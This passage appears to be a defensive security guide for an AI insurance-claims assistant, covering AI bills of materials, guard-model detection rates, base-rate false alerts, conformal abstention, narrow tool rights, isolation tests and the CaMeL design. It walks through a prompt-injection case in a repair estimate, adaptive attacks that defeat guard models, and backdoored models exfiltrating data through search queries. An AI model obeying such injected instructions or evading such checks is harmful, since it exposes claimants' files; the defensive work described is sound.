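Scores in the study start well above zero, so a score of 54 doesn't mean that a model's publisher has supplied about half the documentation. The four required fields (the format's name and version, a serial number and the record's own version) earn 20 points, and the generator can fill them in without any information about the model. The lowest shares observed in each category add up to 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the usual deduction, and 46.6 is also the lowest score in the study. The real range is therefore only about 22 points, and the mean is in its lower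 half.

The tool probably caused some of the blanks. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 records. Many model cards do discuss intended use, which suggests that the generator doesn't detect the text or has nowhere to put it. Several of the empty fields, such as "autonomyType" and "standardCompliance", have names from SPDX's AI profile, although the tool writes CycloneDX files. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. Those rules may also have affected the count of 211 descriptions.

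The figures still justify checking a generated record against the model's page. Among models with both a research paper and a declared dataset, 49% had recorded limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. An integrator choosing between two otherwise similar models could therefore start with the one that has a paper. This is a correlation, though, and adding a link to a paper doesn't teach a publisher about its model's limitations.

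### Why a complete record can be false

The completeness score counts filled fields without checking whether their contents are true. Filling every model-card field in an average record would add about 24 points before deductions, even if the publisher invented the answers. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 records by hand to check that their program had copied the scores correctly, but they didn't compare the records' contents with how the models were trained.

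A generator can work correctly and still produce a false record. The fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face copied its description from the genuine model, so a tool that read it would have attached much of the genuine model's documentation to malware. A high score also doesn't show that the publisher is trustworthy. The 269 records that shared the top score included many redistributed or compressed copies, whose pages can inherit text from the original.

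The integrator can also introduce errors. An accurate record becomes false when a developer edits a prompt on a live server, or when someone replaces an adapter but keeps its file name. Signing the record doesn't help with any of these problems, and CISA treats accuracy and completeness as things to check separately.

Recording where each fact came from makes errors easier to find. According to CycloneDX, citations can link a piece of data to the person, organisation, tool or process that supplied it. The claims assistant's record might cite the third party for the base model's name, and also cite the integrator's own comparison of the weights. A reader can then see that the lineage has some independent support, whereas the licence is supported only by the maker's statement.

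Training-time records provide stronger evidence. Instead of filling in a form afterwards, the developer runs a program alongside the training that computes hashes of the datasets and settings, then the hash of the finished model, and signs them together. Erfan and colleagues describe several such systems:

| System | What it records | What protects the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIBoMGen | Datasets, software environment and model during training | Hashes and signatures |
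| Atlas | Steps in a model's development | Protected hardware and a public log |
| Laminator | Claims about a model's properties | Protected hardware |
| AICert | Training settings, hashes of datasets and the resulting model | Proof tied to the hardware |

If the third party had trained the extraction model with a system like AIBoMGen, the integrator could check that the 18-gigabyte file it downloaded was the output of the recorded training run. If the third party later supplied the invoices, the integrator could use the recorded hashes to confirm that they were the ones used in that run. To check a single suspect invoice without receiving the whole collection, the integrator would need a separately recorded hash for each file, because a single hash of the entire dataset can't be used to check one file alone.

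A maker that controls the training machine could still feed false data to an ordinary recording program. Attestation by protected hardware makes that harder. But neither method detects poisoned invoices in the training data, so even an accurate training record can belong to a backdoored model. The record would still give investigators a list of inputs to examine.

These systems don't help with models already trained without them. If the integrator retrains the extraction model on its own 5,000 invoices, which it may do because of the backdoor risk, it can create such a record itself. It should record the file hashes and settings during the run. Otherwise it would have to reconstruct them later from memory and old logs.

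### Keeping the record current

The claims assistant's record needs attention whenever the product changes, and sometimes when it doesn't. The integrator can build most of the routine into the system that prepares each release:

1. Generate the record during the build. The build program collects hashes and versions from the files it is packaging, and the integrator's staff maintain the facts that a program can't find, such as licences and gaps. If a model, prompt or tool has no entry, the build stops.
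2. Compare the record with what is running. Every night, each production server lists the hashes of the files it has loaded. The gateway for outgoing traffic lists the AI services it has contacted and the model names in the requests. A program compares both lists with the record.
3. Sign the finished record with the integrator's key and store it beside the release.
4. Give every edition a version number and keep the old ones.

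CISA's "generation context" field records whether an inventory was made before, during or after the build. An inventory made from source code before the build may list a library that the finished product doesn't contain, and one made after the build may miss details that the packaging removed. The nightly comparison adds evidence about the running product, which neither inventory can provide.

That comparison can produce three kinds of mismatch. A file that is running but missing from the record may be an emergency fix or something an intruder installed. An entry for something that is no longer running may be left over from an old release. If the name matches but the hash doesn't, the integrator should treat the file as possible tampering until someone explains the change. The gateway list matters because a developer can start using a new hosted model by changing one line of code, without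 adding a file to the servers.

Version numbers should show whether the product or only the record has changed. CISA asks for a new SBOM with each release and a revised one when the author corrects an error or learns something new. Suppose version 4.2 of the claims assistant has record 1.0. If the third party later names its sources of invoices, the integrator issues record 1.1 for the same version. If the integrator then deploys a new Portuguese adapter, it releases version 4.3 with its own record 1.0.

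Old records matter because customers ask about past outputs. In 2028, a claimant may dispute a letter the assistant drafted in 2026, and the insurer will want to know which model and prompt produced it. To answer, the integrator needs both the old records and a log of the product version used for each draft.

Entries for hosted services are harder to keep current because the services can change without a release by the integrator. CISA notes that sending a new inventory for every change in a cloud service could overwhelm both the provider and its customer, and suggests snapshots through an API as one option. If the host offers no snapshots, the integrator can at least update the entry when the host announces a change, when the integrator accepts a new baseline for its reference test set, or once a quarter. Each entry should include the date of the last check so that nobody mistakes an old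 observation for a current one.

The insurer doesn't need every detail, and an attacker can learn from a complete record which old library to target and how the integrator words its instructions. The integrator should therefore restrict access and give customers a version that omits some fields. CISA supports access controls but says they shouldn't stop authorised recipients from loading the data into security tools they trust.

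### Whether anyone uses these inventories

A sceptic could argue that AI-BOMs are paperwork that suppliers produce to satisfy buyers, who then file it away. There seem to be no published figures on how often recipients open them or change a decision because of one. CISA says that organisations with SBOMs can respond to new vulnerabilities much faster, but it gives no measurements. There is even less evidence that AI-BOMs help, as they are newer and harder to fill in.

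Friedman and Leiserson support AI-BOMs but agree that the market is immature. They know of more than one large contractor that says it already uses them internally, and several companies sell tools for making them. They object that the G7 list can't serve as a minimum when every element is optional, and that some elements are too open-ended for programs to compare. One supplier might describe its "security controls" in a sentence and another might attach 40 pages, and a customer's software could do little with either. They warn that unclear expectations could lead some companies to collect too little data and others to spend money on data that doesn't help manage risk.

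They propose starting with a smaller set of fields that companies can supply consistently today. That seems sensible for a ten-person integrator, even if the G7 list is a better guide to what the record might eventually include. The record could begin with identifiers, versions, hashes, lineage, data flows and tool permissions, and link to longer documents for the rest. If nobody can say what decision a field would affect, and no customer or law requires it, the integrator can leave it out.

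The integrator is the record's most likely user, so it doesn't have to wait for customers to show interest. Even if the insurer never opens its copy, the build program can reject an adapter that doesn't match its model, and the nightly comparison can detect an unapproved service. Both checks depend on programs reading the record automatically.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says an inventory alone isn't sufficient and wants companies to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools. This is fairly easy for the claims assistant's libraries, since vulnerability databases list flaws by software name and version. CISA also describes advisories in which a producer states whether a flaw affects its component. These can save the integrator from investigating a flaw in a library function that the product never calls.

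Vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in software, and a poisoned model may disappear from a hub without receiving an entry. A scanner could then read the bill of materials correctly and still not flag the extraction model. The integrator also has to match the hashes and identifiers in the bill of materials against reports from hubs, hosts and security researchers, some of which will be ordinary web pages.

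A short drill can show whether the record works. Once a quarter, someone picks a component at random, such as an old version of the base model. A colleague who didn't build the product then uses the record to find every release that contains the component or anything derived from it, and every customer who received one of those releases. If the colleague has to ask the developers, the integrator should add the missing information to the record before adding any other fields.

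## Screening inputs and outputs while the product runs

The claims assistant reads 100,000 documents a day, and anyone who can file a claim can send it one. The checks on suppliers and models can't show what those documents will contain, so the integrator also needs to screen each document as it arrives and each output before anyone uses it.

Suppose a claimant e-mails a two-page PDF repair estimate for €2,480. The small print includes an instruction for the assistant to e-mail the claim file to an outside address.

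### Six checks on one repair estimate

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Result for the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format and size limits | Programs posing as PDFs, damaged files, huge attachments | Any well-formed document | Passes |
| Detection of unusual inputs | Documents unlike those the integrator has tested | A normal document with one hostile sentence | Passes |
| Guard model | Many instructions aimed at the assistant | Some hostile wording, especially if it is new | Probably flagged |
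| Main model | Nothing reliably, though it often ignores hostile instructions | Instructions that it follows | Probably ignores the sentence |
| Output validation | Impossible values, unknown claim numbers, outside addresses | False but plausible values | Blocks the e-mail if the model tries to send it |
| Sensitive-data filter | Account numbers and other claimants' details in outgoing text | Details in paraphrase | Adds a second barrier to the e-mail |

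The format check is ordinary code that reads the start of the file to confirm it is a PDF and rejects anything over, say, 20 megabytes or 50 pages. The same program can compare the text stored in the PDF with the text visible in a picture of each page, which would expose white type on a white background. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found about 70% of injected instructions on web pages in parts of the code that browsers don't display. Scanners often add an invisible text layer to legitimate PDFs, so the program should flag only hidden words that don't match the visible ones. The instruction in the estimate passes this check because it is visible.

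The integrator can detect unusual inputs with the embedding model it already runs. A program measures the distance between a new document's embedding and the closest embedding among, say, 20,000 past documents. It flags the document if that distance is greater than for 99% of past documents. This would catch a restaurant menu or a form in an untested language. It would probably miss the estimate, which resembles thousands of others except for one sentence that barely changes its embedding. A 99% threshold also flags about 1,000 ordinary documents a day, so the product should send flagged documents to a slower route instead of rejecting them.

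If the guard model misses the injected sentence, the language model may still ignore it. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing real injections. The models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, but in only 0.2–1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. An integrator that converts PDFs to text should therefore try to preserve headings, tables and footers. Most of the injections were crude and weren't written for these models, so an attacker who targets the claims assistant could succeed more often.

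Output validation compares the model's answer with rules and records that the document can't change. A schema, which is a fixed description of the expected fields, might require a real date, a positive amount and a currency from a short list. A program then looks up the claim number, checks that the line items add up to the total, and confirms that the total appears in the document. If the extraction model reported €24,800, the last two checks would fail. If the language model tried to e-mail the claim file, the program would block the message because the address doesn't belong to anyone on the claim.

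These checks can't show that the repair cost €2,480, because a dishonest garage can send an estimate whose figures add up. They also work less well on summaries. A program can confirm that every date and amount in a summary appears in the source, but not that the summary describes the accident fairly.

The sensitive-data filter looks for information that shouldn't reach a particular recipient. International bank account numbers contain check digits, and only about one in 97 random strings in the right format passes the check, so the filter seldom mistakes a part number for an account number. It can also search a draft letter for names and policy numbers from other claims. But a claimant's own bank details may belong in the letter, so the rules have to depend on who will receive it. A phrase such as "since her knee operation" could reveal a medical fact without matching any pattern.

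### What guard models detect

A guard model scores each piece of text, and the product treats text that scores above a threshold set by the integrator as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless text. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false-positive rate (the share of harmless text flagged) at the same threshold.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 18,350 web pages. Half contained an injected instruction, usually one observed on a live website, and the other half were clean copies of the same pages. The team, from Purdue University and the AI search company Perplexity, also trained its own guard model with 0.8 billion parameters. The table gives results for pages in HTML, the code browsers use to build a page. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive figures.

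| Model | Attacks detected | Harmless pages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, the team's own | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

The small guard has the best results, but it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, so it may do worse on insurance mail. The collection also favours attacks that large models detect, because the team kept a page only if three such models mostly agreed that it contained an injection.

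The small guard is also cheaper, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. If a document costs about as much to screen as a web page, screening 100,000 documents a day would cost about $18 a day with the small guard and at least $1,900 with a frontier model.

Results also depend on the format of the page the guard receives. The same guard flagged 7.4% of harmless pages in Markdown, a simple text format, and detected about 94% of attacks. A second version, which reads screenshots, flagged 6.1% and detected about 93%. Other models' performance dropped far more on images. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 78 on its best text format to 38 on screenshots. The claims assistant reads scanned receipts, so the integrator should test its guard on scans too.

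A change of data can hurt detection even more. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured how many attacks detectors caught when only 1% of harmless prompts triggered an alarm. Two small language models trained for the task caught 55% and 74% of attacks in data like their training examples. On a different injection collection, each caught about 10%, and combining one of them with hand-written rules raised that to 12% at best. The models were trained on only 694 prompts, so a larger training set might have helped. When allowed a 5% false-positive rate, the ready-made scanner LLM Guard caught 33% of attacks in that injection collection, but only 0.3% in another whose harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks.

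Insurance letters also contain harmless language that resembles instructions, such as a claimant's "please disregard my previous letter". *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a full set of defences flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved text, mostly because of such language. The system recovered some of these texts by checking the main model's response as well as its input.

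The integrator should test a guard on at least 300 of its own harmless documents, as it did with its file scanner, even if the supplier advertises no false alarms. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found several models that raised no false alarms on 125 harmless queries, 50 of which contained security terms. The true false-alarm rate could still be 2.9%, which would mean 2,900 wrongly flagged documents a day for the claims assistant.

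Some products sold as guard models look for violent, hateful or otherwise unsafe content instead of hostile instructions. *Exstill* (2026) reports that one such guard flagged 9.8% of harmless items in a test by the guard's own developers, while three competitors flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Such a guard might flag an honest description of a car accident but miss a hostile instruction in a repair estimate.

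### Languages and delay

A guard that works in one language may not work in another. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its guard missed four of 4,417 prompt injections in Russian but about 12% of those in English. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which describes an English-only detector, warns users to expect more missed attacks and more false alarms in other languages.

An integrator also has to test mixtures of languages. In 24.4% of Chen and colleagues' pairs, the page and the injection had no language in common, most often because the injection was in English and the page was not. The test set for the claims assistant's Portuguese mail should include harmless Portuguese letters, Portuguese attacks, and English attacks inside Portuguese letters.

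Most guards are fast enough for this product. *Gate AI* (2026) reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds and a mean of 104. At the mean delay, screening 100,000 documents a day one after another would take about three hours. The slowest 5% of checks took at least 571 milliseconds, which a claims handler waiting for a draft might notice. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's median was 14.3 milliseconds, but its developers warn that the figure depends on the server setup. In the same comparison, a guard with 1 billion parameters took 20.5 milliseconds and a smaller one, with 0.6 billion, took 37.2, so an integrator can't judge speed from size alone.

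### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of the assistant's 100,000 daily documents are hostile, and the guard catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless documents:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are real: 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

Staff would have to read about 106 alerts to find one attack. At two minutes each, the day's alerts would take four people eight hours to read. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. To confirm that rate, the integrator would need to screen more than 30,000 harmless documents without a false alarm.

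Nobody knows how many insurance documents are hostile. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 124,000. They searched for known phrases, so they probably missed some. The example assumes a rate about 12 times higher, which is plausible for documents that can lead to a payment.

Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million different pages that a classifier or a keyword search had flagged while a browser agent was in use. Three models reviewed the pages, and 5.3% were confirmed as injections. The classifier alone had flagged roughly 603,000 pages, so even if it had found every confirmed injection, only about a tenth of its alerts would have been correct.

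A slower check on flagged documents can reduce the number of alerts staff have to review. If it dismissed 95% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the real ones, staff would see about 50 false alerts and 8.6 real ones a day, so about one alert in seven would be real. This works only if the slower check makes different mistakes from the guard. The product can also respond to an alert without waiting for staff, for example by processing the document with the e-mail tool switched off, so that a false alert causes very little disruption.

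### Abstaining when the model is unsure

Akinrele and Gowda argue that a safeguard should recognise when it isn't confident enough to decide, and pass those cases to a more expensive model or a person. The extraction model should do the same when it can't read an amount clearly. But a model's raw confidence is a poor guide, because neural networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers.

Conformal prediction is a way to set the confidence threshold from labelled examples. For a target error rate of 5%, the integrator can apply it to invoice totals as follows:

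1. Take 999 labelled documents that the model didn't see in training. For each, subtract the probability that the model gave the correct total from 1. A high score means that the correct answer looked unlikely to the model.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. Suppose this score is 0.70.
3. For a new document, keep every candidate total with a score of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.30.
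4. If exactly one candidate remains, accept it. Otherwise, send the document to a person.

For the repair estimate, the model assigns a probability of 0.96 to a total of €2,480, so the product accepts that total. For a smudged receipt, it assigns 0.52 to €180 and 0.41 to €780, so the product keeps both amounts and a person reads the receipt.

The method works because the new document's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, provided the document comes from the same mix as the 999. The correct total stays among the candidates in 950 of those places, or 95%. That is an average over many possible sets of 999. For any particular set, the figure will usually lie between about 93.6% and 96.3%.

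The 5% target applies to all documents, not just the ones the product accepts. If 80,000 of the 100,000 documents have a single candidate, all 5,000 permitted errors could be among them, which would make their error rate 6.25%. A stricter target also needs more labelled documents. With 999 scores, the integrator can't set a target below 0.1%, and a target of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 scores.

The guarantee fails when the mix of documents changes. Suppose Portuguese invoices make up 2% of the labelled set, and the correct total stays among the candidates for only 60% of them. The average can still be 95% because the rate for the other invoices is slightly higher. If the insurer then expands in Portugal and the Portuguese share rises to 30%, the average falls to about 85%. The integrator can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for each language and recalculating the thresholds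 whenever the model changes.

It also fails when an attacker chooses the document, because an attacker will look for inputs that make the model both wrong and confident. A backdoored extraction model might give the inflated total a probability of 0.99, which would leave only that candidate for the product to accept. Abstention is useful for smudged receipts and unfamiliar layouts, but the integrator shouldn't count on it to stop fraud.

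### Using a second model as a check

An integrator could have a second model read every invoice and accept the total only if both models agree. This seems very safe if the models make mistakes independently. If each is wrong on 2% of invoices, both would be wrong on only about 40 of 100,000, and they would give the same wrong total on even fewer.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset of multiple-choice answers, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger dataset, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but accurate models also shared many errors when they came from different companies.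 An integrator that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less variety than it expects.

If the second model also misreads half of the 2,000 invoices that the first one gets wrong, and gives the same wrong total in 60% of those cases, 600 errors a day pass the check. Agreement is then much weaker evidence than the calculation assuming independent errors suggests, but the second model still exposes the other 1,400 errors. The 60% may be too high for invoices, since a misread digit can produce many different totals, while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options. It may be about right for mistakes that both models are prone to make, such as reading the subtotal as the total.

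Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote discards correct answers that only a minority of models give, so an integrator should send disagreements to a person instead of settling them by vote.

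Even when both models are highly confident in the same answer, it may be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. That comparison covered only 46 questions, too few to estimate reliably how often this happens.

Using a second model is also a poor way to measure the first one's error rate. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given too, and underrated more accurate ones. The integrator can get a fair error rate only from labels written by people.

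The second model is more useful against a backdoor than against ordinary mistakes. The evidence on shared errors comes from ordinary mistakes, whereas a backdoor added by whoever fine-tuned the extraction model shouldn't be present in a model from an unrelated supplier. New Zealand's NCSC recommends comparing several models because a compromised one may give noticeably different answers from the others, but it says the method is complex and may not be practical where the risk is low. For the claims assistant, the integrator could run the second model only on invoices above a certain amount. A simple program that adds up the line items is cheaper still and is unlikely to misread an invoice in the same way as a language model.

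A second model gives less protection against prompt injection, because both models read the same hostile text. But a model may detect an attack that it would follow while doing a task. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models in both roles. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged that injection when asked only to detect attacks. This supports running the guard as a separate step, even if it uses the same model. It also means integrators can't assume that a model that detects attacks well will resist them.

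### Attackers who keep trying

A low success rate protects the product only if the attacker makes few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep the chance below 5% over the same 100 attempts, the integrator would need a success rate of about one in 2,000 per attempt.

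Real attempts aren't independent. The same letter sent 100 times may fail every time for the same reason, in which case the formula overstates the risk. If the attacker learns from each failure, the formula understates it.

In adaptive testing, testers change their attacks in response to a defence. These adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences that did well against a fixed list of attacks. Akinrele and Gowda cite research that found many detectors ineffective against strong or adaptive attacks. In Chen and colleagues' adaptive test, injections that originally worked on at most 4% of tasks eventually succeeded on 31% to 95%, depending on the model. A supplier's 98% detection rate on a public benchmark therefore measures how the guard handles known attacks, and probably overstates how well it would handle a determined attacker.

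Defenders reply that screening is still worthwhile because it makes attacks take more effort and produces alerts. Suppose the guard flags 95% of attempts and the language model follows one in five of the rest, which again gives a 1% success rate. The other 4% fail without an alert. An attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of success, but sets off about 95 alerts. The chance of succeeding before the first alert is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.95), or about 1%. If the integrator blocks a sender after the third alert, the attacker has about a 3% chance of succeeding before being blocked.

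This is a good argument for screening if someone acts on the alerts, though the calculation counts only attempts that reach the assistant. In the base-rate example, the attacker's first alert would be one of about 1,000 that day, so the integrator should group alerts by sender, claim and wording to make three similar letters stand out. The attacker may use new addresses, but many attackers don't put in that much effort. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their collection, so one confirmed alert can help the integrator find many copies.

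New Zealand's NCSC also recommends monitoring outputs, because leaked personal data or odd results may be the first sign of a backdoor. It warns that the data used for comparison must be trustworthy. If the integrator learned what normal totals look like from an already compromised model, the inflated totals would look normal.

Before release, and after any major change to the checks, the integrator can commission its own adaptive test. The testers work on an isolated copy of the claims assistant with invented claims, and the integrator tells them which checks it uses. They should try to cause actual harm, such as an e-mail that leaves the system or a false total that reaches the payment queue, because output validation may still stop a malicious document that passes the guard. They should report how often they succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts, and how many alerts they set off before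 each success. If they can send a claim file to an outside address within a working day, the integrator should remove the assistant's ability to send that file before spending more on the guard.

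## Limiting the damage a misled or failing model can do

Any filter will miss some hostile letters. PIGuard, a guard model, blocked all the fixed attacks in one benchmark. But in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), another model rewrote the attacks over six rounds, and 28% succeeded against the same guard. The integrator should therefore design the claims assistant as if an attacker could dictate every word its language model writes. The damage then depends on what the tools will do with those words. In the original design, the model can read every file and e-mail anyone, so if the insurer has 40,000 open claims, one letter could expose them all.

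*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests this worst case by making a model issue the attacker's own tool calls in 609 trials. With tightly limited rights on the tools, no trial leaked data. In a separate test, the limits also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

### Narrow rights for each tool

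| Part | Original design | Redesign | What a misled model can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File tool | Reads and changes every claim | Reads one claim for ten minutes | Read that claim |
| E-mail tool | Sends anything to anyone | Saves drafts, which a separate program sends to people on the claim | Mislead someone on the claim |
| Payment queue | Accepts any total | Accepts proposals within limits per invoice, payee and day | Propose a false total below the limits |
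| Correspondence search | Searches every letter | Searches letters on the same claim | Pick the wrong letter |
| Account with the model's host | Has no spending limit | Has a daily budget and an hourly request limit | Use up the budget and stop the service |

The model never holds a password in this design. When a letter about claim 4471 arrives, ordinary code gets a token (a temporary credential) that lets the file tool read that claim and nothing else. If the letter causes the model to request claim 4472, the file server rejects the request. An attacker could write someone else's claim number on the letter, so the code should also check that the sender is a party to the claim and leave mismatches to a person. An attacker can also forge the sender's address, so replies should go only to the address in the insurer's records.

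Separating read and write rights is easy here because summarising a letter never requires changing a file. The program that sends drafts contains no model, so instructions hidden in a letter can't manipulate it. It has to check that each recipient belongs to the claim, as output validation does, and that the recipient is allowed to see what is being sent. A claim can have two drivers, and one of them shouldn't receive the other's medical letters.

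Lists of approved recipients block some legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of payees on simulated banking tasks with two recent models. The list blocked seven attacker-directed calls, including payments and password changes. But the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%, because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Each condition had only 20 trials, and both models had resisted the attacks without help. For the claims assistant, a handler could add new recipients on a separate screen, after confirming the address by phone instead of relying on the letter requesting the change.

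Rate limits give staff time to notice an attack. If the assistant sends at most 1,500 e-mails in its busiest hour, the integrator could set the limit at 2,000 an hour. Even if every other control failed, e-mailing 40,000 files one at a time would then take 20 hours. Payments need a weekly limit per payee as well as a check on large invoices, because an attacker who learns that a person checks every invoice above €5,000 will send several for €4,900.

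### Isolation and outbound traffic

Programs that open PDFs have a long history of security flaws. The integrator should run the claims assistant's PDF program in its own virtual machine and delete the machine after each document. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the program then gets access to one document but no passwords.

The firewall should block all outbound traffic except to a short list of destinations, such as the model's host, the insurer's claims system and the mail server. A general web search tool would undermine that list, because a model can put stolen data into a search query. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes backdoored models that leaked users' stored details this way, and notes that strict lists of permitted services reduce the exposure. Data can also leave through a permitted destination, as with uploads to Hugging Face. If an attacker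 has an account with the same model host, a hijacked program could send claim files there using the attacker's API key. The integrator's gateway should therefore insert the integrator's key into every request and discard any other.

These measures are long established. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a security chief quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* said that the defences that mattered were "the unglamorous ones", by which he meant limits on outbound traffic, separated networks and careful handling of credentials.

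AI agents reached outside systems in 2026 when people had misconfigured the isolation around them, so an integrator should test its own isolation and not trust the network diagram. It can put a harmless program in the model's place and have it try to:

- connect to an outside server that the integrator owns, by name and by numeric address
- look up a made-up name under a domain the integrator controls, since data can leave inside the lookup itself
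- read another claim, the server's stored passwords and the cloud provider's internal credentials service
- reach neighbouring servers
- e-mail a test address that isn't on the claim
- call the model's host with a second account's key.

The integrator then checks the logs on its outside server, which should be empty. It should also run the program once from an unrestricted machine, where the connections should succeed, because an empty log might otherwise only mean that the test is broken. The test takes minutes once someone has written it, so it can run every night and after every network change.

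### How CaMeL keeps letters from choosing actions

Limited rights reduce what a misled model can do, but a letter can still influence which permitted action it takes. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models so that the one with access to tools never reads untrusted text. Debenedetti et al. (2025) developed this idea into a system called CaMeL, which also controls where data may go.

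Suppose a claims handler asks the assistant to summarise the latest estimate on claim 4471 and e-mail the summary to the claimant. The following steps adapt the account of CaMeL in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) to this request.

1. A planning model receives the handler's request and a description of the tools, but not the estimate. It writes a short program:

```python
estimate = latest_document(claim="4471")
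summary = ask_reader("Summarise this estimate", estimate)
address = claimant_address(claim="4471")
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. For the second line, it passes the estimate to a reading model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. The summary inherits the estimate's tags because the reading model made it from the estimate.
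4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the integrator's rules. The rule for e-mail might require an address from the insurer's records and a recipient who may read everything in the body.

If the estimate contains an instruction to e-mail the claim file to a stranger, only the reading model receives that instruction, and that model can't send anything. Although the instruction can still make the summary wrong, it can't add a line to the program.

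The tags deal with a different attack. If the handler had asked the assistant to reply to the address printed on the estimate, the plan would match the request, but an attacker could have chosen the address. The tag shows that the address came from the estimate, so the interpreter blocks the e-mail or asks a person to approve it.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office applications, plus hundreds of cases in which the agent reads an injected instruction. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, reran it with three other models and confirmed the protection, but found a much higher cost with two of them:

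| Model | Attacks that succeed, undefended | With CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | With CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports another run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Both papers present a rival system, so their results call for some caution. Still, Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, and found that it reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of five models. Differences in model and setup probably explain much of the gap between these results and the original figures.

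CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for newer models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. (One member of the team also worked on the original CaMeL.) These models may also need the protection less. In the team's version of AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public contest in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model they tried.

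Most of the lost tasks fail because the planning model commits to a program before it has seen any data. It can't plan for "do everything on my to-do list" because it hasn't read the list. It also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. The extra model also adds expense. According to Hempel and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it used about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens of an ordinary agent.

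A general-purpose assistant may not be able to accept these losses, but the claims assistant does only a few tasks. Its developers can write the program for each task themselves, review it once and do without a planning model. The language model then writes only summaries and drafts, while the program controls what happens next. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarises a paper by 11 researchers who recommend the same trade, because agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks are easier to protect.

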